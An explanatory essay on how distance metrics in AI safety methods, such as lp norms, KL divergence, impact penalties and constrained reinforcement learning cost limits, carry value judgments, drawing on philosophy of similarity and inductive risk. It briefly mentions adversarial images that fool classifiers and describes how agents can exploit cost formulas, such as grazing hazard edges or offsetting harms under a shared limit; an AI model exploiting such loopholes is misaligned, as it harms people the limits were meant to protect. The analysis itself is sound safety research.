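# How distance metrics in AI safety methods carry value judgments

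## What a distance is and which choices go into one

Many AI safety methods depend on a distance, a rule that takes two things and returns a number for how far apart they are. Designers use distances to define "near", "similar", "small change" and "little effect" in terms a computer can work with. A robot's controller stops it from coming *near* a person or a hazard by enforcing a minimum clearance. Engineers who test an image-recognition system check that a *small change* to a picture does not change the answer. A designer who wants an agent to have *little effect* on the world beyond its task lowers its score in proportion to how far the world has changed. Developers who train a finished model further keep it *similar* to the original by penalising departures from it.

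The resulting numbers are partly measurements, but they also depend on someone's decisions about what the rule records and how much each recorded thing counts. Some of those decisions shift harm or other burdens from one person to another.

### The systems involved

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step and receives a numerical reward for its actions. Training adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. Anything the reward leaves out has no influence on training, so designers add distances to the reward.

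A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph turned into a list of numbers, and assigns it one label from a fixed set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) studies neural networks that give each possible label a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1, and choose the label with the largest number. Slight alterations to an image can change which label the network chooses. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, mentions altered images that made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

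A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one of these, adding it to the text and repeating. Comparing two language models therefore often means comparing two sets of probabilities.

### Metrics, norms and divergences

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance d that meets these conditions for any things x, y and z:

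- d(x, y) is never negative, and it is zero only when x and y are identical;
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), so the direction of the comparison makes no difference (symmetry);
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through y never shortens the way (the triangle inequality).

Plenty of useful measures fail one of these. Walking time between two houses on a hill is not symmetric, for instance.

Most safety methods describe each thing as a list of numbers and subtract one list from another, entry by entry. A norm then turns the list of differences, v = (v1, v2, …, vn), into a single size. The lp norms all do this by raising the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adding up the results, and taking the p-th root.

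lp(v) = (|v1|^p + |v2|^p + … + |vn|^p)^(1/p), for p of 1 or more

Four measures from this family recur in work on AI safety. The difference (3, −4) shows how they diverge.

- **l1** adds up the absolute values: |v1| + … + |vn|. For (3, −4) it gives 7.
- **l2** is ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance: √(v1² + … + vn²). It gives 5.
- **l-infinity** keeps only the largest absolute value: max(|v1|, …, |vn|). It gives 4.
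- **l0** counts the entries that are not zero, whatever their size. It gives 2.

Strictly, l0 is not a norm, because a norm must double when every difference doubles, and the count of differing entries stays the same. It does yield a metric. Wherever x and z have different entries, y must differ from at least one of them, so the number of differences between x and y plus the number between y and z is at least the number between x and z. The triangle inequality therefore holds, although *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) mistakenly states that l0 violates it.

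Probabilities usually call for another tool. A divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: it is never negative, it is zero only when the two are the same, and it need not be symmetric. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For each possible outcome x, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, multiply by the probability under P, and add up:

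KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

*Beyond Euclidean* (De Boi, Lejoly and Penne, 2026), a review of distances in machine learning, explains the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the extra information needed to encode samples from a distribution P with a code built for another distribution Q. Suppose one language model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and another with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.51 if the first model is P and about 0.37 if the second is. If P gives some probability to an outcome and Q gives it none, the divergence is infinite, but it may be small when P and Q are swapped. A designer who uses this divergence therefore has to decide which distribution goes first.

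### The five choices, in a room

Every safety rule that rests on a distance contains five choices:

1. which features of the situation the description includes;
2. how each feature is weighted or scaled;
3. how the differences combine into one number;
4. what the comparison point is;
5. where the threshold lies, meaning the distance at which the method starts to treat something as unsafe, different or large.

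A household robot that tidies a room illustrates all five. Its designer wants it to cause little disturbance beyond the tidying, and records each unwanted change as a pair of numbers: how many objects were moved, and the damage in units of £100. A room with no unwanted changes scores (0, 0), and the size of a change is its distance from that point.

**Features.** The pair leaves out which objects moved. A cushion pushed to the other end of the sofa and a blind resident's cane pushed behind it both count as (1, 0), so the distance between these two outcomes is zero even though the rooms differ. The rule is therefore a metric on the records but not on the rooms. Carlini and Wagner made a similar, smaller choice for colour images, where each pixel has three colour values. They counted a pixel as changed if any of the three had changed, because they saw little sense in considering an attacker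 who could alter one colour but not another.

When the distance is between people rather than rooms, the choice of features becomes a matter of fairness. A well-known definition of fairness by Dwork and colleagues requires a decision-making system to treat people alike if they are alike for the task at hand, so it needs a measure of distance between people. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) discusses an algorithm that chooses candidates to interview based on properties such as teams managed, financial record and soft skills. Someone must decide which properties are legitimate to use, whether reliable data exist for them, and how to combine such different properties into one number.

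**Weights and scales.** Suppose the robot can tidy in two ways, and we record the number of objects moved and the damage in units of £100. One way moves five objects and breaks nothing, (5, 0). The other moves one object and does £300 of damage, (1, 3). Under l1 their sizes are 5 and 4, so the way that breaks nothing counts as the larger disturbance. If we measure damage in units of £10 instead, the records become (5, 0) and (1, 30), the sizes become 5 and 31, and the order reverses. The same change of units also reverses the order under l2 and l-infinity.

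The change of units altered how much a moved object counts relative to damage, although the room stayed the same. At first one moved object counted as much as £100 of damage, and afterwards as much as £10. Under l1, the two ways of tidying are equally distant when one moved object counts as much as £75 of damage. De Boi and colleagues point out that using the standard norms implicitly assumes equally scaled features, which real data rarely have, and they list neglecting scaling among the common mistakes.

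One routine way to set a scale is to divide each entry by the range of values it can take. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for testing how well classifiers withstand altered inputs, does this, using a range such as 0 to 255 for the brightness of a pixel. The method works well for pixels because they all share one range, but a moved object and a damage bill have no common range. A designer who invented a maximum for each would still be deciding how much one counts relative to the other.

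Another common approach is to set the scale from past data. The Mahalanobis distance does this by giving less weight to differences in directions where the data vary a lot, and more weight where they vary little. When the features are uncorrelated, it divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation (its typical spread) and then applies l2. In a home where the daily damage bill has a standard deviation of £300 and the daily number of moved objects has a standard deviation of 1, the £300 breakage counts as 1, and the two ways of tidying score 5 and about 1.4. The breakage adds little to the distance because the damage bill in that home varies so much. That is sensible for spotting odd data points, but hard to defend as a way of deciding how much a breakage matters to the people who live there.

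**Combination.** The next comparison, still in £100 units, is between an outcome with three objects moved and £300 of damage and one with no objects moved and £400 of damage.

| Outcome | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.24 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixed outcome is the larger disturbance under l1 and l2 but the smaller one under l-infinity. Once the robot has done £300 of damage, it can move up to three objects without increasing the l-infinity distance, because only the largest entry counts. Under l1, every moved object adds to the total. A resident who minds small annoyances adding up has reason to prefer l1, while one who fears a single large loss may prefer l-infinity.

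The designer has to choose a **comparison point** from which to measure the distance. For example, a child might take two toys off a shelf and leave them on the floor while a robot is working. If the designer compares the final room with the room at the start, both toys count against the robot. If the designer compares it with the room as it would have been without the robot, neither toy counts, because the child would have moved them anyway. The other methods need a comparison point too. For a classifier it is the original photograph, and for a language model in further training it is the earlier model.

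**Threshold.** Suppose the robot's total distance under l1 must stay below 4.5, with damage measured in units of £100. The robot may then break £300 worth of crockery while moving one object, but it may not move five objects unharmed. A lower limit gives the residents' things more protection but leaves more of the room untidy. The effect of a limit also depends on the norm. A limit of 4 under l-infinity allows four moved objects together with £400 of damage, which is a distance of 8 under l1. If a method subtracts a penalty instead of setting a limit, the size of the penalty per unit of distance has a similar effect.

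### Value judgments, conventions and mistakes

A value judgment, in the sense that matters for safety rules, is a choice that the facts and the stated purpose do not settle and that affects who bears which harms or burdens. The exchange rate between money and moved objects in the room example is such a choice. Repair bills show what the damage cost, and "tidy up without much disturbance" states the robot's purpose, but neither determines how many pounds a moved object is worth. A high rate is worse for the person who pays for breakages, while a low rate is worse for whoever has to search for things in the wrong place.

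A choice is a technical convention when the facts leave it open and nobody's harms or costs depend on it. Carlini and Wagner report pixel changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Others use 0 to 255, where a limit of 8 is equivalent to about 0.031 on the first scale. *Foolbox* also offers the mean squared difference, the average of the squared entries, which ranks changes to images of a given size exactly as l2 does. This measure breaks the triangle inequality, but that does no harm in a test that only checks which of two changes is smaller, provided that anyone who switches measures also converts the threshold. Similarly, the room's damage can be measured in units of £10 if each unit then counts for a tenth as much.

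A choice is a mistake when the facts or the purpose settle it and the designer gets it wrong. For example, if a programmer enters damage in pence and forgets to convert it to pounds, £300 of damage counts as 30,000, and the robot will move every object in the house to avoid breaking a saucer. People may suffer from this, but no one judged that a moved object matters as little as a penny. The programmer can fix this by correcting the code, whereas a disputed exchange rate between damage and moved objects needs to be debated by the people it affects.

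Some philosophers of science use a wider notion of value-laden choices. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls technical choices value-laden because they tend to promote characteristics that the builders find desirable. It includes cognitive values, such as a preference for systems that use few resources. Most design decisions are value-laden in this sense. The narrower sense is more useful for sorting distances, because it includes a preference for less computation only if the saving leaves somebody else worse off.

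The literature on inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, deals with thresholds. According to *Inductive Risk*, more evidence reduces uncertainty but cannot show that the reduction is sufficient. For example, an engineer can test how often a robot that keeps half a metre away still touches someone, but the results cannot establish how often is acceptable. Writing for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues likewise make no recommendation on the acceptable level of risk because, they say, it depends on the application.

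Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxin to argue that the consequences of error also bear on earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method and describing the data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds a similar trade-off between errors in a contest to predict people's life outcomes. Weighing these errors takes a value judgment, because wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict may leave policy less effective than it could have been, while wrongly concluding the opposite may send public money to systems that do not work.

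MacGillivray (2019), writing about the regulation of risk, disagrees with part of this. He argues that estimates and the choice of models should aim to correspond with reality, and that value judgments belong in a separate, explicit analysis of the decision. The proposal is attractive for the clearance around a robot. Engineers would estimate the chance of contact at each distance, and someone with the authority would pick the distance and give reasons. The weights inside a distance metric are harder to separate out, because there is no true number of pounds per moved object for an estimate to match. By MacGillivray's own standard, then, that rate should appear in the explicit analysis, where the residents can dispute it, rather than in a choice of units.

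## Whether any measure of similarity can be neutral

The tidying robot's exchange rate may be one case of something much broader. Work in philosophy and psychology suggests that no measure of likeness is neutral. For safety methods, the argument runs like this:

1. Any two things are alike in countless respects and different in countless others.
2. A distance therefore has to select some respects and weight them.
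3. Neither the things themselves nor logic determines the selection.
4. In a safety method, a different selection moves harm from some people to others.
5. So the selection is a value judgment.

It is hard to dispute that things can be alike in countless ways and that a distance metric must select among them. The next two claims hold only with restrictions, and those restrictions determine how many of the distance metrics used in AI safety the conclusion applies to.

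### Why a distance has to be selective

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, describes baggage at an airport check-in. An onlooker may notice the bags' shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares more about their weight, and the passengers about their destination and owner. Two red suitcases of the same make look almost identical to the onlooker. If one holds books and is going to Lima, and the other is almost empty and going to Oslo, the pilot and the passengers have reason to consider them very different.

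The obvious ways to define similarity without an observer's judgment all fail. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share every property, nothing is similar to anything else. Counting shared properties gives every pair the same score. The physicist Satosi Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans.

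The proof treats a property as the class of things that have it. Two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, form eight classes: the empty one, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. The two swans belong together in two of these, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. Swan A and the duckling also belong together in two, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and so do swan B and the duckling. With n objects there are 2ⁿ classes. Any given pair belongs together in 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out. With ten objects, that is 256 out of 1,024. Goodman gives the same count but leaves out the empty class, so his total for three objects is seven.

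The result carries over to real distances, which compare short lists of features rather than every possible class. Suppose we describe birds by two yes-or-no features, white and large, and use the l0 distance, which counts the features on which two birds differ. If we add every feature that "and", "or" and "not" can build from those two, such as "white or large but not both", we get 16 features, including one that every bird has and one that no bird has. Any two birds that differed at all now differ on exactly 8 of them. For example, if two birds differ in whiteness, we can pair each feature F with the feature "either F or white, but not both". If the birds agree on F, they disagree on its partner, and if they disagree on F, they agree on its partner, so each of the 8 pairs contributes exactly one difference. The original ranking of the birds by similarity survives only if someone leaves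 out the composite features or gives them less weight.

The theorem rules out only one way of being neutral, which is counting every respect equally. It doesn't show that a duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans in any ordinary sense.

The natural reply is that most of these classes are irrelevant to similarity. Nobody thinks that a swan resembles the Eiffel Tower because both belong to the class containing just those two things, and many philosophers hold that only some properties, which they call natural, make the things that share them really alike. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) presents a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling result and Goodman's puzzle about "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to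 different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Scientists have good reasons to prefer "green" that have nothing to do with who gets hurt.

The reply rules out gerrymandered features, so a designer has far fewer features to choose from than the theorem suggests. But many natural features remain, and they have no built-in weights. The mass, position and fragility of a vase are all natural properties, but physics does not determine how many metres of displacement are equivalent to a crack.

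### Human judgments of likeness

If the things being compared do not settle the weights, people's judgments of how alike they are may not settle them either. Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that such judgments do not behave like distances, which is a problem for a designer who wants to build a distance that reproduces them.

A metric has to be symmetric, but Amos Tversky found that people's similarity judgments can depend on the order of comparison. He gave two groups of 77 Israeli students the same 21 pairs of countries and asked them to rate how similar the first country was to the second. The order within each pair was reversed for one group. The ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second. Another 69 students chose which of two sentences they would rather use for each pair. For one pair, 66 of them preferred to say that North Korea is similar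 to China, and 3 preferred the reverse.

Tversky also gave a reason to doubt the triangle inequality, though he did not claim to refute it. Jamaica is near Cuba on the map and Cuba was near Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia seemed to have nothing in common, so the distance between them seems greater than the other two distances combined. Even the rule that everything is at distance zero from itself is doubtful, because people recognise some identical pairs as identical more often than others.

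In place of a distance he proposed what he called the contrast model:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

S(a, b) is the similarity of a to b, and A and B are their sets of features. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those only a has, and B − A those only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the thing they are asked about than to the thing they compare it with, so α is larger than β.

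Some invented numbers show how the asymmetry arises. Let the features that North Korea and China share have a prominence of 6, those of North Korea alone 2 and those of China alone 5, and let θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 6 − 1.6 − 1 = 3.4, and that of China to North Korea is 6 − 4 − 0.4 = 1.6. The gap disappears if α equals β. Tversky expected them to be equal when people are asked how similar two countries are *to each other*.

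Later experiments have given the asymmetry less support. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, asked 84 American students to rate countries and animals on a scale from 1 to 9. When they presented the country pairs on their own, the average rating was 5.48 with the more prominent country second and 5.39 with it first. These pairs included five of Tversky's own, which also showed no asymmetry. They found the asymmetry in ratings only in a final experiment, which varied the direction of comparison within each person's set of questions.

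Tversky also found that people give extra weight to features that sort the objects in front of them into groups. A replication database lists one attempt to replicate this finding, with a mixed outcome. According to FORRT's *Features of similarity*, Evers and Lakens (2014) reproduced an average effect of 4.75 per cent but found no sign of the effect in a further analysis, where it was 0.41 per cent.

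Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in others, so a designer who turns people's ratings into a metric may lose little by assuming it. The problem for neutrality is the weights given to shared and distinctive features. In another of Tversky's studies, as Aguilar and Medin recount, people judged East and West Germany to be both more similar to each other and more different from each other than Sri Lanka and Nepal. The contrast model can explain this if people give more weight to shared features when asked about similarity and to distinctive features when asked about difference. In that case, whoever words the question has some influence over the resulting distance.

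### What context and purpose can settle

Decock and Douven, in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, think that philosophers gave up on similarity too soon. They defend an account from Peter Gärdenfors's book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), on which people do not compare things in one all-purpose space. They have many spaces, for colour, time, shape and so on. A context brings some of these into play and can stretch or shrink the distances within them. With straight-line distance, a simple version looks like this:

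d(x, y) = √(w1·(x1 − y1)² + … + wn·(xn − yn)²)

The context c determines the weights w1 to wn. For the pilot, a bag's colour has zero weight and its mass has a large weight. If every weight is positive, the result is a proper metric on the recorded features, and a different context gives a different metric.

The account is also compatible with Tversky's asymmetry, because people may use a different space to answer "how similar is North Korea to China?" than to answer the reverse question. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024), which tests language models on the country comparison, suggests how this could work in people. Someone who reads "North Korea" first may think of political system, culture and proximity, which the two countries have in common, while someone who reads "China" first may think of size and economy, in which they differ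 greatly.

Goodman complained that similarity is hopelessly ambiguous outside a context, and Decock and Douven respond by building the context in. Goodman did not object to similarity within a context. In another of his examples, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red, so the first two belong together by colour. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, and Goodman is thirsty. His thirst determines which respects matter, so a distance that grouped the glasses by colour would be mistaken.

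This narrows the argument to cases in which the people affected want different things from the comparison. Nobody at the table wants to drink the acid, but interests differ when a machine at an airport decides which bags to load together. The airline wants an even load, a passenger with a tight connection wants bags sorted by destination, and the owner of a cello wants fragile things kept apart. They all share one context in the ordinary sense of the word. Gärdenfors's weights follow once we know whose concerns define that context, but these people disagree about whose should.

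A stated purpose can help determine which similarity measure to use, especially when the purpose is prediction. In *Second-Order Induction*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) study agents who predict new cases from similar past ones and learn from the same record how much each attribute should count towards similarity. An agent forecasting house prices, for example, might learn to give floor area a lot of weight and door colour almost none. With many observations and few relevant variables, a single similarity function fits best, so agents with the same data are likely to make the same predictions. There is usually more than one best function when the variables are many and the observations few, and finding one is computationally hard.

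Some choices in safety methods are therefore technical. If a robot uses a distance only to predict whether it will knock over a vase, its designers can determine how to weight speed against clearance from a long enough record of near misses. They must still choose what to predict, and the dispute is often about that choice. A record of broken vases doesn't show how bad it is to break one, or whether a resident would rather lose a vase than trip over a chair. Where data are scarce, several weightings may fit the record equally well but affect people differently in cases that have not come up yet.

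### Who bears the errors

The claim that a selection shifts harm between people draws on the argument from inductive risk. Rudner (1953) gave an early version of it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, arguing that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be before anyone accepts a hypothesis. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could be less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians often use a 5 per cent limit for one kind of error, but Rudner quotes an admission in a textbook of the time that there is nothing sacred about the figure.

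Douglas identifies who is harmed by each kind of error in research on whether a chemical causes cancer. A false positive makes a harmless dose look dangerous and leads to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while a false negative makes a dangerous dose look harmless and damages public health. For a given experiment, a stricter test reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Larger experiments reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

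The dioxin studies show how the same trade-off arises when researchers describe their data. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published one of them in 1978, and pathologists have since re-examined its slides of rat livers at least twice, counting a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the paper industry asked seven experts to examine the slides, and they could not agree and resorted to majority votes. A pathologist will tend to understate the danger by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling them all cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

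A distance in a safety method involves the same kind of trade-off. A robot that treats anything within a metre as too close will make more needless stops than one with a limit of half a metre, but it will hit fewer people. The longer limit therefore protects people who walk past the robot but delays those who depend on its work. The choice of features and weights can also favour some people over others. If a household robot measures damage by repair bills, a scratch on a £500 table counts for more than the loss of a lodger's only £20 kettle, so the robot will take more care around expensive things and their owners.

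Values do not fix a threshold by themselves, though. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) bring in signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, and point out that the right threshold also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the danger is present at all. For a robot that must decide from a sensor reading whether a person is in its way, the standard rule is to stop when

P(reading | person) / P(reading | no person) > ((1 − p) / p) · (cost of a needless stop / cost of a missed person)

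where p is the share of cases in which a person is there. Suppose that missing a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing. If a person is present once in 100 cases, the right-hand side is about 0.1, and the robot should stop even when the reading is several times likelier without a person than with one. If a person is present once in 10,000 cases, it is about 10, and the robot should stop only on strong evidence. The two thresholds differ about a hundredfold although the values are the same. Two designers with different thresholds may therefore have no quarrel about values, only different buildings in mind.

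Some critics of Rudner would keep values out by having scientists report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner answers that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This is not very convincing, since people can state a probability as their best estimate without treating it as settled. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments, drawing on the difference between private and public decisions. Douglas replies to the critics that the people who make the decisions never see most of the earlier choices, such as how a pathologist sorted the borderline slides.

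The proposal is of little help for a robot in operation. The robot may compute the probability that someone is in its way, but it then has to stop or carry on, and whoever programmed it has already chosen the probability at which it stops. The proposal is much better suited to testing a system, because a tester does not have to act on the result.

Testers can also publish results under many metrics and let readers choose. The choice makes no difference when one outcome is worse on every feature. For example, if one way of tidying moves more objects and does more damage than another, it is the larger disturbance under l1, l2 and l-infinity, whatever positive weights we put on the two features. Such comparisons are neutral about weights, but they become rare as the number of features grows. If the features vary independently and ties do not occur, the chance that one of two outcomes is worse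 on all n features is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is one half for two features and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is higher if the features tend to rise and fall together.

Somebody also has to decide which features go into the report. If testers included every conceivable metric, some would contradict any given ranking, so a useful report covers a limited set. During training, an agent's reward is a single number, so the designer has to combine the metrics or pick one.

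### The dispute over hand-written distances

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued over the same question on an online forum. The contributor who opened the discussion warned that someone who reduces a philosophical problem to finding the right distance function has probably made no progress, because the right function depends on values and is as hard to specify as they are.

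One example was the claim that Lincoln would not have been impeached if he had escaped assassination. To assess it, we might look for the possible world closest to ours in which he survived. But that could be the world where the shot missed or the one where someone discovered the plot a day earlier.

At a workshop in 2018, a small group spent a couple of hours trying to define when two algorithms are similar. They turned to the related question of when two mathematical proofs use the same ideas, and tried counting proofs as similar if a chain of small edits led from one to the other, with every step still a valid proof. This definition fails because one can add an unrelated one-line proof to the end of a long proof, which is a small edit, and then delete the long proof bit by bit. Two proofs with nothing in common then count as similar. The example shows how easily a reasonable-looking distance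 can go wrong, but it is poor evidence that distances carry value judgments, because the group made an ordinary mistake and could see that their definition didn't serve its purpose.

One commenter replied that the problem was hand-coding distances rather than using them. Face recognition systems successfully use a distance between pictures of faces that neural networks have been trained to learn. But the commenter agreed that specifying a good distance is not much easier than specifying a good objective. The original contributor accepted the correction and limited the warning to distances that someone has to write out in full. Engineers still seem to need those to prove that no small change to a picture will fool a classifier, since the proof requires an exact definition of "small". A distance that was always right about pictures would be about as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

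Another participant doubted that distances must carry values. If there were one AI for every possible set of goals, the participant argued, almost all of them could use the same metric in their own thinking and lose almost nothing, even though they could never agree on a common goal. A critic objected that "almost all" depends on how the possible sets of goals are weighted, which reintroduces values. A simpler objection applies to safety methods. An agent that only thinks with a metric can correct for the metric's faults, but an agent whose reward falls with distance cannot, because the metric is part of what it learns to pursue.

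In a related exchange, one researcher expected networks given richer data, including touch and interaction with the world, to form roughly the human concept of a tree. A sceptic granted this for trees but not for values. The sceptic argued that people mostly agree about what a tree is but disagree about values, and even about what values are, so nobody could check whether a network had learned the correct distance.

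The success with faces supports the sceptic's distinction. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, and engineers can train a network on millions of pairs for which they know the answer. There is no comparable record of how much a misplaced cane matters next to a broken cup. A network could learn a distance from residents' ratings of such things, but that distance would reflect how those particular residents weigh them.

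## Safety margins around hazards in reinforcement learning

A hazard margin is the clearance an agent must keep from a state or object that someone has declared unsafe. Clearance affects training only after a designer turns it into a number and decides how that number changes with distance and how large it can get. The designer has to make these choices even though clearance itself seems to be the most factual of the distances in AI safety, since anyone can check it by measuring.

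### Reward under a limit on cost

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent comes too close to a hazard. That requires an exchange rate between getting the job done and causing harm. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids stating one by keeping two separate scores, a reward r and a cost c. Training then looks for the policy, meaning the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, that solves this problem:

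maximise E[Σ γ^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c_t] ≤ d

Σ sums over the steps t of a run, E averages over many runs, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. The limit on the total cost is d.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a robot that must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path is the riskiest, but a robot with too strong an incentive to avoid risk never reaches the rock. The paper also points out that many training methods penalise an agent only once its total cost has passed the limit. With a limit of 25, these methods treat a total of 24 as no worse than 0. The formula also leaves harm below the limit unpenalised.

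Researchers compare such methods on shared simulated tasks. OpenAI released an influential set of these tasks, Safety Gym, in 2019, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it. The simulated robots travel to goals or push boxes, and their cost rises when they enter a hazardous area, touch a pillar or displace a fragile vase. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster successor, classifies a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below the customary limit of 25. Its comparison of the two benchmarks on a task with a speed limit used episodes of 1,000 steps.

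If each time step in a hazard counts as 1 towards a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, the agent can spend 2.5 per cent of its time there. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds for the four-legged robot in the speed task, so it could speed for 1.25 seconds out of every 50. A warehouse robot with the same allowance could spend 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift in an area it should never enter.

The limit of 25 isn't based on anything about the simulated hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also tried limits of 15 and 35, and lowering the limit by 10 reduced the agent's reward much more than raising it by 10 increased it. On two of their eight tasks, at the easiest level, an agent that ignored cost still finished within the limit. In a benchmark, the figure is a convention, because nobody gets hurt and a shared limit makes results comparable. It becomes a value judgment when someone uses the same figure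 for a machine that works around people and their belongings.

The limit also applies to the average cost per episode. If nine episodes have a cost of zero and a tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 20 and the policy counts as safe. Averaging may be acceptable when the cost measures wear on a robot's wheels, but it does not protect a person who is harmed in the tenth episode.

Designers also choose whether different kinds of harm share a limit. In their formal problem, Ji and colleagues give each cost its own limit. In their navigation tasks, Tomilin and colleagues add the costs of touching solid obstacles and entering hazardous areas into one total. A single total lets an agent offset a collision by staying out of hazardous areas, which separate limits would forbid. The total therefore sets an exchange rate between harms, even though the constrained problem seemed to avoid the need for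 one.

### Grazing the edge and standing in the middle

Benchmarks differ in how the cost depends on distance. For a round hazard with radius r whose centre is at distance x from the agent, a yes-or-no cost is 1 when x is at most r and 0 otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues use this kind of cost for cube-shaped hazards and for a robot arm that must not cross marked patches. Their cost for cylindrical hazards is max(0, 1 − x/r), which rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre. For a walking robot that must not step on certain zones, they square that expression.

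The table shows the cost of one step at three depths, with a maximum of 1 in each case, and how many such steps it takes to reach a total of 25.

| Position | Yes-or-no | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the edge (x = 0.9r) | 1 (25 steps) | 0.1 (250 steps) | 0.01 (2,500 steps) |
| Halfway in (x = 0.5r) | 1 (25 steps) | 0.5 (50 steps) | 0.25 (100 steps) |
| At the centre (x = 0) | 1 (25 steps) | 1 (25 steps) | 1 (25 steps) |

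The yes-or-no cost is the same just inside the edge of a hazard as at its centre, so an agent already inside has no reason to stay near the edge, except that it can leave sooner from there. One step at the centre counts as much as ten steps near the edge under the linear cost, and as much as a hundred under the squared cost. An agent could spend a whole episode of 1,000 steps just inside the edge and finish with a total squared cost of 10, well within the limit.

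The right shape for the cost function depends partly on the hazard. A robot that rolls one centimetre too far over the top of a staircase falls all the way down, so a yes-or-no cost fits. Heat and noise increase closer to the source, and an engineer can measure by how much. But the engineer can't determine by measurement whether a hundred slight exposures are as bad as one severe exposure, especially if they happen to a hundred different people.

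Smaller details of these formulas also carry assumptions. Dividing by r means that being halfway into a hazard gives the same cost whether the hazard is 20 centimetres or 2 metres across. The walking robot's cost counts only the deeper foot in each zone, then sums across zones. A second foot in the same zone adds nothing if it lands no deeper, just as smaller entries add nothing under l-infinity, while a foot in another zone adds to the total, as it would under l1.

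All three costs are zero outside the hazard, so an agent that misses it by a millimetre is penalised no more than one that misses it by a metre. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to reach a target near two pillars without observing their size or exact position. Trained with a penalty for collisions only, it learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of them. This worked when the pillars had the training radius of 3 centimetres, but when the radius was 5.5 centimetres, fewer than 10 per cent of the arm's attempts reached the target without a collision.

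Hao then added a penalty that starts 8 centimetres from a pillar's surface and grows with the square of the intrusion:

((0.08 − gap) / 0.08)², for gaps from 0 to 0.08 metres

The arm now kept 47.9 millimetres away, and more than 88 per cent of attempts succeeded at every radius tested. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times as large produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The arm generally kept its distance only when the formula rewarded distance. The margin made the arm's path about 19 per cent longer, which protects whatever stands near the arm but delays whoever is waiting for it.

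### Why distance is not danger

Even a generous margin can be wrong, because danger depends on what can still happen, and distance measures only where things are now. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second and 40 metres from 20 metres per second. If a wall is 10 metres ahead and the car can only brake, it stops in time at the lower speed and hits the wall at the higher one, but a cost function based on the gap gives both cases the same cost.

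No single clearance is right for both cars. A 40-metre margin would protect the fast one but keep the slow one from ever parking. This is an ordinary mistake in choosing features, since the description leaves out speed, which avoiding collisions requires.

### The worst margin still to come

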